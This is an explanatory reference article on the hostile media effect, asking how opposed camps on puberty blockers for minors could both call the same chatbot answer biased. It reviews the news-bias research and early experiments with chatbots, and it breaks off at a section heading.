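# When both sides call the same chatbot answer on gender medicine biased

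## What it means when both sides call one answer biased

The hostile media effect is the tendency of people with strong opposing views to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Psychologists at Stanford University demonstrated it with television news in 1985, and later researchers found it in coverage of subjects including genetically modified food and a strike at a parcel company. People now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a newspaper or a doctor, including some about medical transition for minors, on which people hold firm, opposing views. A developer whose chatbot answers these questions can expect complaints that an answer favours transgender activists and that the same answer favours their opponents. Either complaint may be correct, but the contradiction between them does not show which one is, or whether either is.

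The short text below, the "test answer", is an example written for this reference, not copied from a chatbot. It responds to a hypothetical parent who has asked what puberty blockers are and whether a 13-year-old should take them.

> Puberty blockers pause puberty, and doctors have long used them to treat early puberty. Some major medical associations support them for carefully assessed adolescents with gender dysphoria. Systematic reviews rate the evidence of mental-health benefit as low certainty, and researchers are still studying their effects on bone density and fertility. Several countries have restricted the use of blockers. A specialist can discuss the options.

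Readers on both sides might object to the sentence on systematic reviews, which are studies that gather the research on a question and grade it. The formal grade, certainty of evidence, is how confident the reviewers are that a measured effect is close to the true one. A reader who wants minors to have access to the drugs might write to the developer: "A frightened parent will read 'low certainty' as 'does not work'. Doctors give children plenty of drugs on evidence no better than this, and you don't attach a warning to those." A reader who wants the drugs restricted might write: "You put the most important fact after the medical associations and then softened it. If nobody can show that the drugs help, say so. And 'still being studied' makes a child's bones and fertility sound like a minor detail."

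The first of these invented readers objects to a missing comparison and to how a parent will interpret a technical term. The second objects to the order and tone. Neither calls the sentence false, but both allege slant, meaning that the text favours one side through its claims, omissions, wording or emphasis. They are reporting perceived slant, which may come from the text, the reader or both. Moving the sentence to the top would please one of them and anger the other, but a plain explanation of "low certainty" might meet part of each complaint.

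### The treatments and the two camps

Gender dysphoria is the distress that some people feel because their gender identity does not match the sex recorded at their birth. Gender medicine treats it with puberty blockers, hormones and surgery. Puberty blockers suppress the hormonal signals that drive puberty, which can delay bodily changes but not reverse them. *NH trans teens ask judge to pause rule banning Medicaid-funded gender-affirming care* (New Hampshire Bulletin, 2026) reports that a lawyer for transgender teenagers pressed this point on a federal judge. The hormones are oestrogen and testosterone, which produce changes such as breast growth or a deeper voice, some of them permanent. Surgery alters the chest, the genitals or other features.

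The test answer covers only blockers, but public argument and policy often group the treatments together. The rule in that New Hampshire case, for example, took effect in October 2026 and stops Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, from paying for blockers or transition surgery for anyone under 18. A reader who has been arguing about surgery may therefore judge the test answer by what it leaves out about surgery.

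Supporters of access hold that minors should be able to receive medical transition after assessment. Much of their case is about who should decide. After North Dakota's Supreme Court let the state's ban stand, the legal director of the advocacy group Gender Justice wanted such decisions left to families and their doctors, not politicians (Iwasaki Milbauer, 2026, *North Dakota Supreme Court upholds ban on gender-affirming health care*). Supporters of restriction hold that medical transition for minors should be banned or confined to research. Their arguments tend to start with harm. New Zealand's government, for example, banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers for gender dysphoria because it believed the drugs could cause harm (Otago Daily Times, 2026, *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*).

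People within each camp hold different views. Some supporters of restriction are politicians who deny that gender dysphoria is real, as the New Hampshire Bulletin says President Trump and Republican leaders do. Others take the condition seriously but think the evidence for the drugs is too thin. The bans also differ, and those in New Hampshire and New Zealand let children already in treatment continue. Supporters of access range from clinicians who want long and careful assessment to activists who distrust the medical framing altogether.

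Many people belong to neither camp. In the New Zealand judgment, the court found a rational basis for limiting some young people's access to blockers, but struck down a complete ban on new prescriptions as disproportionate. Someone who agreed with both parts of that ruling would not fit easily into either camp. This report calls people with no firm position on the issue uncommitted readers. They are useful for comparison with the camps, though their opinion is not a measure of truth.

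### The absolute and the relative effect

The hostile media effect comes in two forms, and a rating scale makes the difference plain. Suppose that readers rate the test answer from −3 to +3, where −3 means a strong slant towards restriction, 0 means neutral and +3 means a strong slant towards access. These are some patterns that the average ratings could take, with invented numbers:

| Supporters of access | Supporters of restriction | Pattern |
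|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Absolute effect: each camp places the answer on its opponents' side of neutral |
| +0.5 | +2.5 | Relative effect: both see a lean towards access, but disagree about its size |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | No effect: the camps agree on direction and size |
| +1 | −1 | The reverse: each camp sees the answer as being on its own side |

The absolute effect is the strong form. With the relative effect, the camps may agree on which way the text leans, but each sees it as less favourable to its own side than the other camp does. In the table's second row, supporters of access think the text leans slightly their way, while opponents think it leans heavily that way. The camps are two points apart in both rows, but at different places on the scale.

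Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, credits Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia with introducing the term "relative" in 2001 for news that does lean one way. In that usage, the absolute effect applies to neutral coverage. This distinction works in a laboratory, where the experimenter can choose or write the text. It works badly for someone judging a chatbot, because the two sides dispute whether the answer is neutral. It is safer to use both terms only to describe the pattern of ratings.

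The two forms also carry different dangers. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* associates the original effect with people who see bias where none exists and so may discount useful information. With the relative effect, readers whom a slanted text favours may also fail to notice the slant. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* (Feldman, 2011) found this in three online experiments with openly opinionated news programmes. Partisans saw less bias in a programme they were disposed to agree with than non-partisans did, and much less than their opponents did. One camp's silence about a chatbot answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer treats the other camp fairly.

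Both forms require the two camps to judge the same text, but ordinary complaints seldom involve the same text. In *Revealed*, an investigation for the LGBTQIA+ newsletter QueerAF, Parsons (2026) put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found at least one legal or medical term in 94% of the 504 responses. Chloe Turner, the investigation's researcher, concluded that the systems' "neutral middle" was "not neutral at all". On the sceptical side, Allison claims in *Helpful or Harmful?*, an article published by the campaign group Genspect, that ChatGPT's built-in guardrails tilt it towards "trans positive responses". His main evidence is ChatGPT's reply to a question about detrans.ai, a chatbot that draws on posts from an online forum for people who have stopped or reversed a transition.

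Parsons and Allison were judging different replies to different questions, so both could be right about what they saw. Their complaints are therefore not an example of the hostile media effect, although they resemble one. Goldman and Mutz similarly point out that if a Democrat finds one newspaper too Republican and a Republican finds a different one too Democratic, nobody can be sure that either has misread anything. The complaints also are not all about whether the answers favour restriction or wider access. Turner objects that clinical and legal authorities set the terms of the answers, and that objection could apply even to an answer that argued for wider access purely on clinical grounds.

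### Three explanations for the same complaints

If members of both camps read the test answer and call it biased against them, the answer may be slanted, the readers may see slant that is not there, or both may be true.

Both sides can be right to call an answer biased, because its slant can differ from one sentence to the next. Suppose a version of the test answer claimed that every medical association supports blockers and, two lines later, that the drugs make all patients infertile. Each side would have a valid complaint, but the errors might cancel out to an average rating near zero. A judge who looked only at the average would pass an answer with two false statements in it.

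Readers' expectations may also make a fair answer seem biased. A supporter of access who thinks the case for blockers is strong will find an even-handed paragraph too negative, and a supporter of restriction will find the same paragraph too favorable. Both may be honest and careful readers. But complaints don't always reflect what people perceive, and the messages that arrive are a poor sample of readers. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, the paper that established the effect, note that partisans sometimes protest simply to win better treatment, and that satisfied partisans are unlikely to write in.

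The mixed case is the awkward one, because proof of either fault leaves the other standing. A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to spot from ratings. Let *s* be the true slant of the answer on the −3 to +3 scale. Let *a* be the distance by which supporters of access misread it towards restriction, and *b* the distance by which supporters of restriction misread it towards access. The two average ratings are then

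- supporters of access: *s* − *a*
- supporters of restriction: *s* + *b*

Take the ratings from the table's first row, −1 and +1. They fit a neutral answer that both camps misread by one point (*s* = 0, *a* = *b* = 1). They fit equally well an answer that leans half a point towards access, which supporters of access misread by 1.5 points and their opponents by 0.5. They even fit an answer with a full point of slant towards access, in which case supporters of restriction have read it exactly right and the whole error lies with the other camp. There are two ratings and three unknowns, so the ratings alone cannot pick out one solution. (The sums also assume that the answer has a true slant which a number could express. People who disagree about the medicine may well disagree about that too.)

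Uncommitted readers may not be able to settle which side is right. Vallone and colleagues warned against treating the neutral group in their own study as the more accurate one, partly because people who call themselves neutral may lean further to one side than they realise.

So complaints from both sides don't prove that an answer is fair, although some journalists take comfort from them. The UW-Madison news release *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* quotes Ron Seely, a newspaper reporter whose article on mercury emissions drew protests from both environmental groups and utilities. He felt that he had in a way done his job if both sides complained. Albert Gunther, who studies the hostile media effect at the same university, tells journalists not to overreact to such complaints. But he also cautions that news can be biased as well as audiences, which Seely's rule leaves out. The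 Stanford researchers acknowledged at the outset that the media are presumably sometimes "guilty as charged".

### Who has to judge

Developers face the question most directly, since they can change the answer. If they mistake a reader's expectations for a fault in the text, they may cut an accurate statement, such as the one on low certainty, and leave the next parent less informed. They may also blame angry readers for a real fault and leave it in place for everyone who asks. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. Perceived bias can do harm even when the text is sound. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when the researchers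 had led them to see it as biased against their party. A correct answer on puberty blockers might be less persuasive for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test that topic.

Auditors, who test systems from outside, have to decide what to measure. The study behind The Spokesman-Review's headline judged the quality of advice, grading five chatbots' replies to health questions and finding about half of the replies problematic. The audit in Parsons measured framing by counting legal and medical vocabulary. Turner allows that a response may be "accurate in a narrow sense" and still, in her view, go wrong. An answer could pass either audit and fail the other. Calling an answer biased does not specify which kind of fault is meant, so an auditor has to work that out before choosing a test.

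Clinics face this problem when they put a chatbot on their website, or when a family brings in a printed answer and asks whether to trust it. They also have to keep up with the law. "Several countries have restricted them" is true, but a clinic in New Zealand that left it unqualified after the High Court's ruling would mislead local families by omission. A supporter of access who pointed this out would be right about the text, even if they were wrong about other things. Reporters often hear about an answer from one camp first. Before writing that a chatbot is biased, or that it must be balanced because everyone objects to it, a reporter needs the exact question, the full answer and the date of the answer.

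## Why opposed readers see bias in the same news report

People with opposed views on a divisive subject usually disagree about the slant of a text on it, however carefully it is written. Knowing how large this ordinary disagreement is helps a developer judge whether two angry letters about the test answer are a sign of trouble. Four decades of experiments with news reports give a rough figure, though results vary widely between studies. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the disagreement, which differ on whether the readers are doing anything wrong.

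### The Beirut experiment

Vallone and colleagues had found partial evidence of the effect in earlier work. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, 66% of whom said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. But when supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated specific newspaper and magazine articles after the election, they showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over, so the researchers decided they needed a subject people cared about more strongly.

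In September 1982, after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television covered the massacre and the question of how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students six segments from ABC, CBS and NBC news, 36 minutes in all. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Some came from psychology classes and some from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. The two camps already disagreed about the event itself. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

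Everyone saw the same tape, mostly in small groups of mixed opinion, and then filled in a questionnaire. These are the average answers to some of the questions:

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Personal views of the editors (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
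| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The first row shows the absolute effect, which is large. The camps are 3.8 points apart, on opposite sides of the midpoint. Each camp also believed that the editors privately disagreed with it and that the programmes would turn undecided viewers against its side.

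*The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* reports that neutral viewers in the experiment found the coverage relatively balanced, but their average rating of 3.8 was more than a point below "fair" and much nearer to the pro-Israeli students' rating. If the neutral viewers were right, the pro-Israeli students misjudged the tape by 0.9 points and the pro-Arab students by 2.9. However, neutral viewers who said they knew little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli students' impression, while the better-informed ones gave ratings about midway between the two camps.

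Vallone and colleagues did not independently measure the slant of the footage, so the ratings cannot show how far either side misjudged it.

In both camps, students who rated their own knowledge higher tended to see more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab ones. These students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the two influences are hard to separate, although knowledge was the better predictor. A developer should therefore be careful with a complaint from someone who plainly knows the medical literature, because the details may all be correct while the verdict on the whole answer is still too harsh.

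### How large a gap to expect

The Beirut study is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect because its result was the largest of the 46 that Krismer pooled from 23 experiments. Its effect size was 2.24, while the pooled average was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). These figures are Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two camps' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a camp (the standard deviation).

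These effects are easier to understand by comparing random pairs of people, one from each camp, who both rate the text. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 means that in about 68% of pairs, each person sees the text as less favourable to their own side than the other person does. The figure would be 50% if there were no effect, and about 94% for an effect as large as the one in Beirut.

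If ratings of the test answer within each camp have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the scale from −3 to +3 (an invented but plausible figure), the average of 0.67 gives an expected gap between the camps of 0.67 × 1.5, or about one point. A neutral answer might then get −0.5 from supporters of access and +0.5 from supporters of restriction, even with nothing wrong in the text.

Treating one point as a threshold would be a mistake, because the confidence interval describes the average over many studies. Single results ranged from −0.49, where the effect was reversed, to the 2.24 from Beirut, and eighteen of the 46 results were not statistically significant. About 80% of the variation was between studies, so the subject, the text and how researchers recruited people may matter more than the average does. A gap of two points would be larger than usual but not extraordinary.

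An earlier meta-analysis, by Hansen and Kim in 2011, found an effect of similar size using a looser method. According to Krismer, they combined 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367), which converts to a *g* of roughly 0.62. They tested whether the effect varied with the medium, the method (experiment or survey) and how involved people were in the issue. Only involvement made a significant difference, with stronger effects among more involved people.

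Krismer objects that the earlier analysis used the wrong kind of regression, and that some of its studies asked about news in general instead of showing everyone the same text. He included only experiments with a specific report and a rating scale that recorded the direction of bias. His average was close to the earlier one, which is somewhat reassuring, although 12 of his 23 studies were also in the earlier set.

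The two analyses disagree about involvement. Krismer found no significant difference between more and less involved samples, and the less involved had the higher average (0.81 against 0.62). But Hansen and Kim counted people as highly involved if researchers had recruited them from interest groups, whereas Krismer went by whether researchers had kept only people with strong opinions. Neither method separates the kinds of involvement in gender medicine. A study of South Korean students described in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* found that people saw more hostile bias when an issue touched their values, but not when it had consequences for their own future. If the same held here, a campaigner with no personal stake might see more bias in the test answer than a parent whose child is waiting for an appointment. One study of students is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason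 not to treat everyone with a strong interest alike.

Krismer also found that the effect shrank by 0.06 for each later year of publication. This trend should be read with caution because the Beirut study, which had the largest effect, dates from 1985, while the other 22 studies date from 2001 to 2018. He found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but he warns that many of his figures came from preliminary or secondary measures, which would not have affected whether a study was published.

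The effect itself was well established by 2015, when Perloff reviewed three decades of research and could draw on scores of experiments and surveys from different places. Its causes were less settled, and the review still listed selective recall, selective categorisation, different standards and prior beliefs about the media as possible explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

Those four routes, with two further accounts, make different predictions about how readers would treat the test answer:

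| Explanation | Prediction for the test answer |
|---|---|
| Selective recall | Each camp later remembers more of the sentences that hurt its own case. |
| Selective categorisation | Both camps remember the same sentences, but each counts a neutral one, such as "A specialist can discuss the options", as helping its opponents. |
| Different standards | The camps agree on what the answer contains and whom each sentence helps, but each thinks that its opponents' points do not belong there. |
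| Prior belief about the source | The gap changes when readers are told that someone else wrote the same words. |
| Concern about reach | The gap grows when readers think that many others will see the answer. |
| Reasoning from prior beliefs | The gap depends on how confident readers already are about the medicine. |

The first three explanations concern what happens to the content once someone has read it. Vallone and colleagues had evidence that viewers perceived the same tape differently, since pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and pro-Israeli students thought 16%. Faulty memory or disagreement over which references count as favourable could produce that result. The questionnaire asked for percentages, so the researchers could not separate the two.

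They also found evidence that the camps judged the coverage by different standards. The camps still disagreed about bias even when the researchers adjusted statistically for how much favourable and unfavourable content each viewer reported. In the table of answers, pro-Israeli and neutral students gave nearly the same account of the content (16% and 19% favourable, 57% and 54% unfavourable), yet the pro-Israeli students rated the treatment of Israel as significantly more biased. They seem to have seen much the same programme but judged it by a stricter standard. The pro-Arab students differed from the neutral ones in both their account of the content and their rating of bias.

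To choose between these accounts, researchers have to ask people about particular items as well as their overall impression, as Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart did in 2004. According to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, their study and two later ones tested the accounts more stringently, and selective categorisation was the most viable. The handbook links it to an older theory of attitudes, according to which people with strong views reject a wider range of statements. That range then includes mild sentences that an uncommitted reader would pass over.

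Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, showed television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and of abortion to people on both sides of each issue, then tested their memory and asked about bias. Participants tended to class specific items as favourable to their own position, which should have made the coverage seem friendlier, but those with views on the Middle East still called it hostile. Selective categorisation may be the best supported of the three explanations, but people do not always categorise items in the direction that the hostile media effect requires.

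In the abortion half of that experiment, the researchers found a much less consistent pattern of hostile judgements, so strong feelings and two organised camps were evidently not enough to guarantee the effect. Abortion is arguably closer to gender medicine than Beirut is, since it is also a medical treatment that people dispute partly on moral grounds.

### Expectations about the source

Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken could explain the hostile judgements they did find by combining people's attitudes on the issue with their existing beliefs about media bias. Someone who expects a network to be unfair may find whatever it broadcasts unfair.

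Other researchers have tested this by attributing the same text to different newspapers. In experiments reviewed in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, sports fans found a balanced story about their team less hostile when they thought it came from their hometown paper than when they thought it came from a rival town's. Indonesian students thought the same article was biased against Christians when it carried a Muslim newspaper's name, and against Muslims when it carried a Christian newspaper's name.

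A more recent test has the advantage that the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz (2022) gave 817 Americans a neutral news item of at most about 600 characters, not much longer than the test answer. The item was labeled as coming from either CNN or Fox News and described a police officer either killing or saving a civilian. Two or three weeks earlier, the researchers had asked participants about their politics, the two outlets and the police, to adjust for those opinions.

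Participants then rated the item from 0 (unbiased) to 4 (biased). When the story about the killing carried CNN's name, perceived bias rose by 0.17 for each step from liberal to conservative on a seven-point scale, or about one point between the extremes. Under the Fox name, the extremes differed by only about 0.13. For the rescue story, changing the name did not significantly change the gap between liberals and conservatives. The researchers also ran a second experiment, with 819 people and news about COVID-19 rules. They conclude from both that partisans see neutral reports from the other side's outlets as biased, but that this perception had little effect on their willingness to share them.

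This study replicates the source effect well, but the hostile media effect less well. Its rating scale measured how biased the item seemed but not in which direction, so Krismer would have excluded the study from his analysis. The rescue story showed no effect. Readers' expectations about an outlet seem to matter only when something in the story could be read as biased, and a sentence about a rescue may offer less of that than a sentence about a killing. In the test answer, readers would probably suspect bias in the sentences on evidence and national restrictions, but not in the one on early puberty.

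It is still unclear how expecting bias affects readers. They may judge a report by its source's name without reading it carefully, or the name may lead them to interpret individual sentences as hostile. An editor could do little about the first problem. Clearer wording might help with the second, if people read far enough to notice it.

### Concern about other readers

Psychologists already knew that people tend to see mixed evidence as support for their own side, a bias called biased assimilation. This seems to contradict the hostile media effect, in which people see mixed news as hostile to their side. In 1979, two of the Stanford researchers and Charles Lord had advocates and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the findings it liked, criticized the others and became more convinced of its view.

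Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested whether the size of a text's audience affects how biased opposed readers think it is. According to UW-Madison, they gave the same text about genetically modified food to researchers who favoured biotechnology and members of a food cooperative who opposed it. Some participants thought the text was an article in a national newspaper, and others thought it was a student's essay. Krismer calculated from the study that the effect was 0.81 for the newspaper article and 0.12 for the essay, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On some measures, the essay's readers thought it favoured their own side.

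On this account, people who read something with a small audience mostly compare it with their own opinion. If they imagine the public reading it, they worry about its influence on others, and the other side's points look more dangerous. That fits the Beirut students, who expected neutral viewers to turn against their own side.

Later results are mixed. Using data from a 2006 study by Gunther and Liebhart, Krismer calculated effects of 0.50 and 0.55 for text that seemed likely to reach a wide audience, and 0.02 and −0.16 for text that did not. But a 2012 study by Brubaker produced 0.52 in the wide-reach condition and 0.55 and 0.50 in the two conditions Krismer classed as low-reach, so the audience seems to have made no difference there. Across all the results Krismer compared, the wide-reach ones averaged 0.71 and the others 0.20, but the second average came from only five results in three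 studies, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A newspaper article differs from a student essay in more than its audience. Readers have opinions about newspapers but few about any particular student, and they may excuse in a student what they would call bias in a professional. Comparing two newspapers is therefore more useful. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* cites a study in which readers judged a national paper less favourably than a regional one, but people may also hold firmer opinions about the national paper. Concern for other readers probably contributes to the effect, but these experiments have not fully separated that concern from beliefs about the source.

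### Reasoning from prior beliefs

In most of these explanations, the reader is making some kind of mistake, but in another, the reader's suspicion is reasonable. Someone who is confident of a claim, perhaps for good reasons, has grounds to doubt a source that denies it, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that showed 5°C on a hot afternoon. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied this reasoning to news in 2006.

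A small calculation shows how both camps could turn against the test answer. Suppose the evidence for puberty blockers is either strong, unsettled or weak. A supporter of access puts the chances at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a supporter of restriction puts them at 10%, 10% and 80%. Neither knows whether the writer is careful or careless, so each starts by giving the writer a 50% chance of being careful. A careful writer reports the true state of the evidence 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. A careless writer picks one of the three at random.

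Now both read that the evidence is unsettled. For either of them, the chance of a careful writer saying so is

(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.17

and the chance of a careless one saying so is 0.33. By Bayes' rule, which gives the sound way to revise a belief on new evidence, the probability that the writer is careful becomes

0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.33) = 0.34

Both readers now trust the writer less, and each believes that the error favours the other side, though neither has misread or misremembered the report. Trust would stay at 50% for a reader who had thought the three states equally likely, and rise to 66% for one who was already 80% sure that the evidence was unsettled.

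The same rule also requires both readers to become less sure of their views on the medicine. The supporter of access should go from 80% to about 69% confident that the evidence is strong, and the opponent from 20% to about 31%. A reader who loses trust in the writer but doesn't change their view of the medicine at all is not following the rule. In principle, measuring readers' views before and after reading could therefore help distinguish sound reasoning from defensiveness.

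This account explains why the best-informed Beirut students saw the most bias, since they had more to compare the programmes with. It also explains where different standards might come from. Vallone and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, in which partisans who believe that most of the reliable evidence favours them find an even-handed sample of it unrepresentative. But they thought that partisans had formed this belief by accepting evidence for their own side too easily and scrutinising the rest. Inferring from the belief that a report is unrepresentative can be sound even if the belief itself came from years of one-sided reading.

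Reasonable distrust is a weaker explanation for the difference in counts. A person may have good cause to distrust a programme, but that gives no grounds for thinking that 42% of its references were favourable when someone with opposite views counted 16%. The student-essay result is also hard to explain this way, because the readers' beliefs about genetically modified food did not depend on the label. A defender could reply that people blame a student's errors on ignorance and a newspaper's on bias. Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz still found an effect after adjusting for prior opinions, which suggests that those opinions are not the full explanation. However, they measured opinion about the police with only two short ratings, which may have missed much of what people believed.

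The accounts can all be partly true, and they call for different responses to a complaint. If a supporter of restriction remembers the test answer as endorsing blockers, showing them the text again may be enough. If they read it accurately but are confident that the drugs do harm, the dispute is about the evidence, and changing the answer's tone won't settle it.

### News coverage of gender medicine

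Supporters of access and supporters of restriction have both complained about how the New York Times and the BBC cover gender medicine. These disputes lack most of the features that made the Beirut experiment informative, despite their resemblance to it.

Critics of a news organisation, like people who complain about chatbots, may be objecting to different items. Vallone and colleagues noticed a related problem in their telephone survey. Voters who said the media were fair might have seen more of the coverage that favoured their candidate, so the difference could have come from what voters watched rather than how they judged it. The researchers addressed this as far as possible by showing everyone the same tape.

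Even when critics have the same article in mind, their complaints don't show how large the effect is. In 1980 Time magazine printed two letters about the same profile of Reagan. The first called it a "slick hatchet job", and the second asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him. The letters illustrate the hostile media effect, but they establish only that two readers disagreed. Estimating a gap like the one in the pooled studies would require surveying a sample of each camp, including satisfied readers.

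Complaints also influence one another. Research on American politics in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* links Republicans' perceptions of media bias to what conservative leaders say about the press and to conversations with like-minded people. Similarly, a reader who first learns of an article on puberty blockers from a campaigner's criticism may already expect a particular paragraph to be biased. Fifty complaints about that paragraph may then reflect one person's judgment that the other forty-nine trusted, though that judgment may still be right.

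Whether complaints of bias are right depends on the article, which critics of the complainants sometimes forget to check. According to the handbook, content analyses have found no systematic bias in the news media, but its example dates from 2000. Even without systematic bias, a particular report on gender medicine could leave out an important review or misquote a doctor. The evidence and the rules have also changed during these disputes, so two complaints made years apart about the same words may concern different faults.

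## How far the effect carries over to chatbots

Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer is written for one reader, who can argue back, and it has no human author. Any of these differences could strengthen or weaken the hostile media effect. Researchers have tested some of these differences more than others, and mostly on American party politics. Their results suggest that readers on opposing sides often agree on which way a chatbot's answer leans but disagree on how far.

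### What differs from news

The instructions given with a question can change how balanced a chatbot's answer is. The Washington Post put political questions to six leading chatbots in 2026 and found that most leaned left, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 giving the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The newspaper's instructions included a 30-word limit and a request for ninth-grade English. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results with the same instructions. In the post's tests, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions.

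The test answer has 63 words. Cutting it to 30 would probably mean dropping either the medical associations or the systematic reviews, and one side could then rightly complain about the omission. The word limit would have caused that omission, and the person complaining may never have seen the limit.

Answers can also change with the person asking. Two parents are asking different questions if one writes that a school is "pushing" blockers and the other that a child "needs" them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised this issue in studies of their own models, because people who put their politics into a question may expect the answer to reflect it. The substance of the answers may vary less than their wording. The fact-checking chatbots in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave highly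 consistent verdicts on the same headline across conversations.

In some of the news experiments, people saw little or no hostility in a text that they thought few others would read. A private chatbot answer goes to one person, so a supporter of restriction might object less to the test answer in a chat window than on a front page. But people also know that a chatbot answers many others, and the invented complaint about how a "frightened parent" would read the test answer is an example of concern about those other readers. An answer also reaches a large audience once someone posts a screenshot. Researchers could test the effect of audience size by showing people the same words as a private reply and as a widely shared image.

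A reader can also ask a chatbot what "low certainty" means, and the reply might settle the complaint or provoke another. People who give their opinion of a chatbot after a conversation are judging the whole exchange, and they can be wrong about the chatbot's stance. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave chatbots a Democratic or Republican label and had them agree or disagree with people's views. Of 1,983 participants, 73.4% correctly identified whether the chatbot was meant to agree or disagree with them. Across the four combinations of label and stance, the figure ranged from 53.6%, close to chance, to 96.5%. Some participants may have misread the chatbot, and some chatbots may have drifted from their instructions, which cannot happen with a printed article.

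### Whether a machine seems fairer

Machines belong to no party, so people might expect less bias from them than from journalists. Researchers call this expectation the machine heuristic. A 2021 experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman supported it, since people saw less bias in journalists presented as "NewsBots" than in human ones. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports a similar result, although participants trusted the human journalists more.

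Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, tested whether a machine byline narrows the gap between opposed camps. In January 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, they showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Donald Trump. Five headlines were hostile to him, five were favourable and five were neutral, according to a separate group of 90 people who had rated them beforehand. Each participant saw all the headlines under one byline, which named a reporter, an algorithm or both. They rated each headline from −5 (biased against Trump) to +5 (biased in his favour). These are the averages for the neutral headlines:

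| Byline | Trump's opponents | Trump's supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | +0.51 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| Algorithm and reporter | +0.30 | −0.55 | 0.85 |
| Reporter | +0.38 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Each camp's average rating of the neutral headlines fell on its opponents' side of zero under every byline, which is the pattern of the absolute effect. However, Jia and Liu did not test whether each average differed from zero, and the −0.10 in the last row is smaller than its standard error of 0.15. Both camps saw the hostile headlines as slanted against Trump, but his supporters rated them about one point further from neutral than his opponents did. This relative effect also appeared under all three bylines.

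Participants rated algorithms as less credible than reporters, but the byline did not significantly change the gap between the camps. After adjusting for people's beliefs about machines, Jia and Liu report a larger gap under the algorithm's name for hostile headlines, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). They found nothing comparable for neutral or favourable headlines.

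Based on the spread of ratings implied by the standard errors, the gap for neutral headlines is roughly 0.8 standard deviations under the algorithm's byline and 0.4 under the reporter's, compared with Krismer's pooled average of 0.67 for news research. The 0.8 and 0.4 figures are probably too high for a single text, because averaging each person's ratings over five headlines reduces the spread.

These results need not contradict the studies in which people saw machines as less biased, because a machine byline could make both camps somewhat less suspicious without narrowing the gap between them. All three studies also used bylines, which are a weak substitute for a conversation with a chatbot. In Jia and Liu's experiment, a computer program wrote all the headlines, including those credited to a reporter, and some were garbled ("Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings").

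Newer experiments use chatbots but answer slightly different questions. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* used bots designed to lean left or right, and people felt politically closer to a bot that shared their leaning. The effect was moderate. If someone who had used a bot from their own side were paired with someone who had used a bot from the other side, the second would report the greater distance more often than the first, by 29 percentage points. But the bots also relied on different websites, so people may have been noticing real differences in the text. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) applies the theory of hostile media perception to chatbots by having a foreign or a domestic system correct false claims about climate change for people in China. That design tests suspicion of a foreign source, which is only part of what divides the two camps on gender medicine.

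### When both parties see the same lean

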